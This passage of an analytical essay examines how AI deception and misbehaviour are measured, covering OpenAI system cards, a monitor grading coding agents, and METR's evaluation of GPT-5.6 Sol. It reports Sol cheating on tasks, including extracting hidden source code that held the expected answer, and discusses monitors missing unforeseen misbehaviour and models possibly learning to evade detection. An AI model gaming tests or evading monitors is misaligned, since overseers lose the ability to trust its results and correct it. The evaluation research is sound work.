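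The flags also cover behaviour that varies widely in seriousness, so even a monitor that applied this definition perfectly would not measure strategic deception. For example, the one category in which gpt-5-thinking did worse was deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required it, and OpenAI notes that there was often nothing relevant to cite.

### System cards since GPT-5

Adding up the categories in successive cards doesn't give a trend, because the list of categories can change. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added two behaviours, asking for unnecessary confirmation and using the calculator tool to avoid citations. A longer list can raise the total even if the model behaves as its predecessor did.

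OpenAI has also begun to estimate flag rates before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut them off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. According to The Decoder, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Because the prompts come from real users, they are much closer to ordinary use than test prompts are. However, if the same automatic labels supply both the prediction and the outcome, the 92% shows only that the method predicts flags, and false positives could be as predictable as true ones.

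OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a useful check on such simulations, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrote responses in its own old conversations and OpenAI compared the resulting flag rate with the rate in actual use. The two rates should match because the model and the conversations are the same, but they differed enough for OpenAI to warn of meaningful bias. For GPT-5.5, the estimated rate of fabricated facts went up. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations creates false positives in this category, and that it may affect the two models differently. That would be the same kind of error as in the example with false positive rates of 1.0% and 1.3%.

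OpenAI used a monitor to grade misaligned behaviour by its internal coding agents from 0 to 4. The monitor gave grade 3 in 0.01% of cases for both models and never gave grade 4. One false positive per 10,000 transcripts would account for every grade 3, so the figure means little until people have read the flagged cases.

OpenAI measured the monitor's recall on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled grade 3, running the monitor ten times on each. Recall was 97.6%, or about 205 of 210 runs. The repeated runs measure the monitor's consistency, but the sample is still only 21 transcripts. A monitor that catches 87% of such transcripts would catch 21 in a row about one time in twenty. On 63 borderline cases, recall at grade 3 was 69%.

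OpenAI then removed each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle a type nobody had thought of. The monitor still graded 95% of the grade 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and staff mainly review grades 3 and 4. The published recall therefore applies to known types of misbehaviour.

### One model, three time horizons

An evaluator also has to decide what to do with a flagged result. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model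 extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of flagged runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below Mythos Preview under METR's usual scoring method and far above it under either alternative.

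The first and last rows roughly bound how long a task Sol can do honestly. The first is right if Sol could have solved none of the flagged tasks without cheating, and the last is right if it could have solved all of them. Both depend on METR's flags being correct. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in every row, so even the first row's 11.3 hours could be too high. A legitimate solution flagged by mistake would make that figure too low.

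Leaving out the flagged runs would be fair only if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. A model probably cheats more when it is stuck, in which case this method removes mostly failures and overstates the model's ability. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. With the flagged runs excluded, the upper end of METR's interval is more than five years of full-time work. PVT studies that drop their indeterminate cases have a similar problem.

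METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Reruns, shared errors and new versions

Running the same prompt a hundred times shows how often the model deceives on that prompt, but little about other prompts. If 1,000 transcripts come from running 100 prompts ten times each, and results within a prompt correlate at 0.5, the transcripts contain about as much information as single runs of 180 separate prompts. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 independent observations will be less than half as wide as it should be.

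False positives on a performance validity test (PVT) come from many people who fail for different reasons, so a large sample from one clinic at least reflects the usual mix of reasons there. But all of a model's transcripts come from the same trained network. If the monitor mistakes one of the model's habitual phrases for an admission of deceit, it may repeat the error in thousands of conversations, and collecting more transcripts from that model will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated rate.

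Adding a second AI judge may not help much either. Suppose the evaluator pairs the monitor that has a 1% false positive rate with a second judge of the same accuracy, and counts only transcripts that both flag. If their errors are independent, precision rises from 17% to 95%. If the second judge also flags half of the first monitor's false positives, precision rises only to 27%.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges are alike. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess human reviews of 82 papers alongside reviews by three AI models from different companies. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the points they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that overlap must be valid criticism, so it doesn't measure shared mistakes directly. But the scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses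 in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. Two AI judges therefore call for the same caution as two memory-based PVTs, and a human reader is a better second check than another model.

Clinicians can use a PVT for decades because people's memory for pictures doesn't change much from one generation to the next. A model's successor may arrive within months and reason differently. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who assumed that the monitor's recall was the same for Astra as for Sol would probably underestimate how much deception the monitor misses in Astra. If recall falls by a third and the new model deceives as often as the old one, the number of true flags also falls by a third, and the new model looks more honest.

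METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a developer that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learnt to avoid detection. A low flag rate may therefore reflect evasion, just as a clean PVT record may come from a well-coached litigant. If flags fall in a new version, an evaluator would need to measure recall again on deceptive transcripts from that version.
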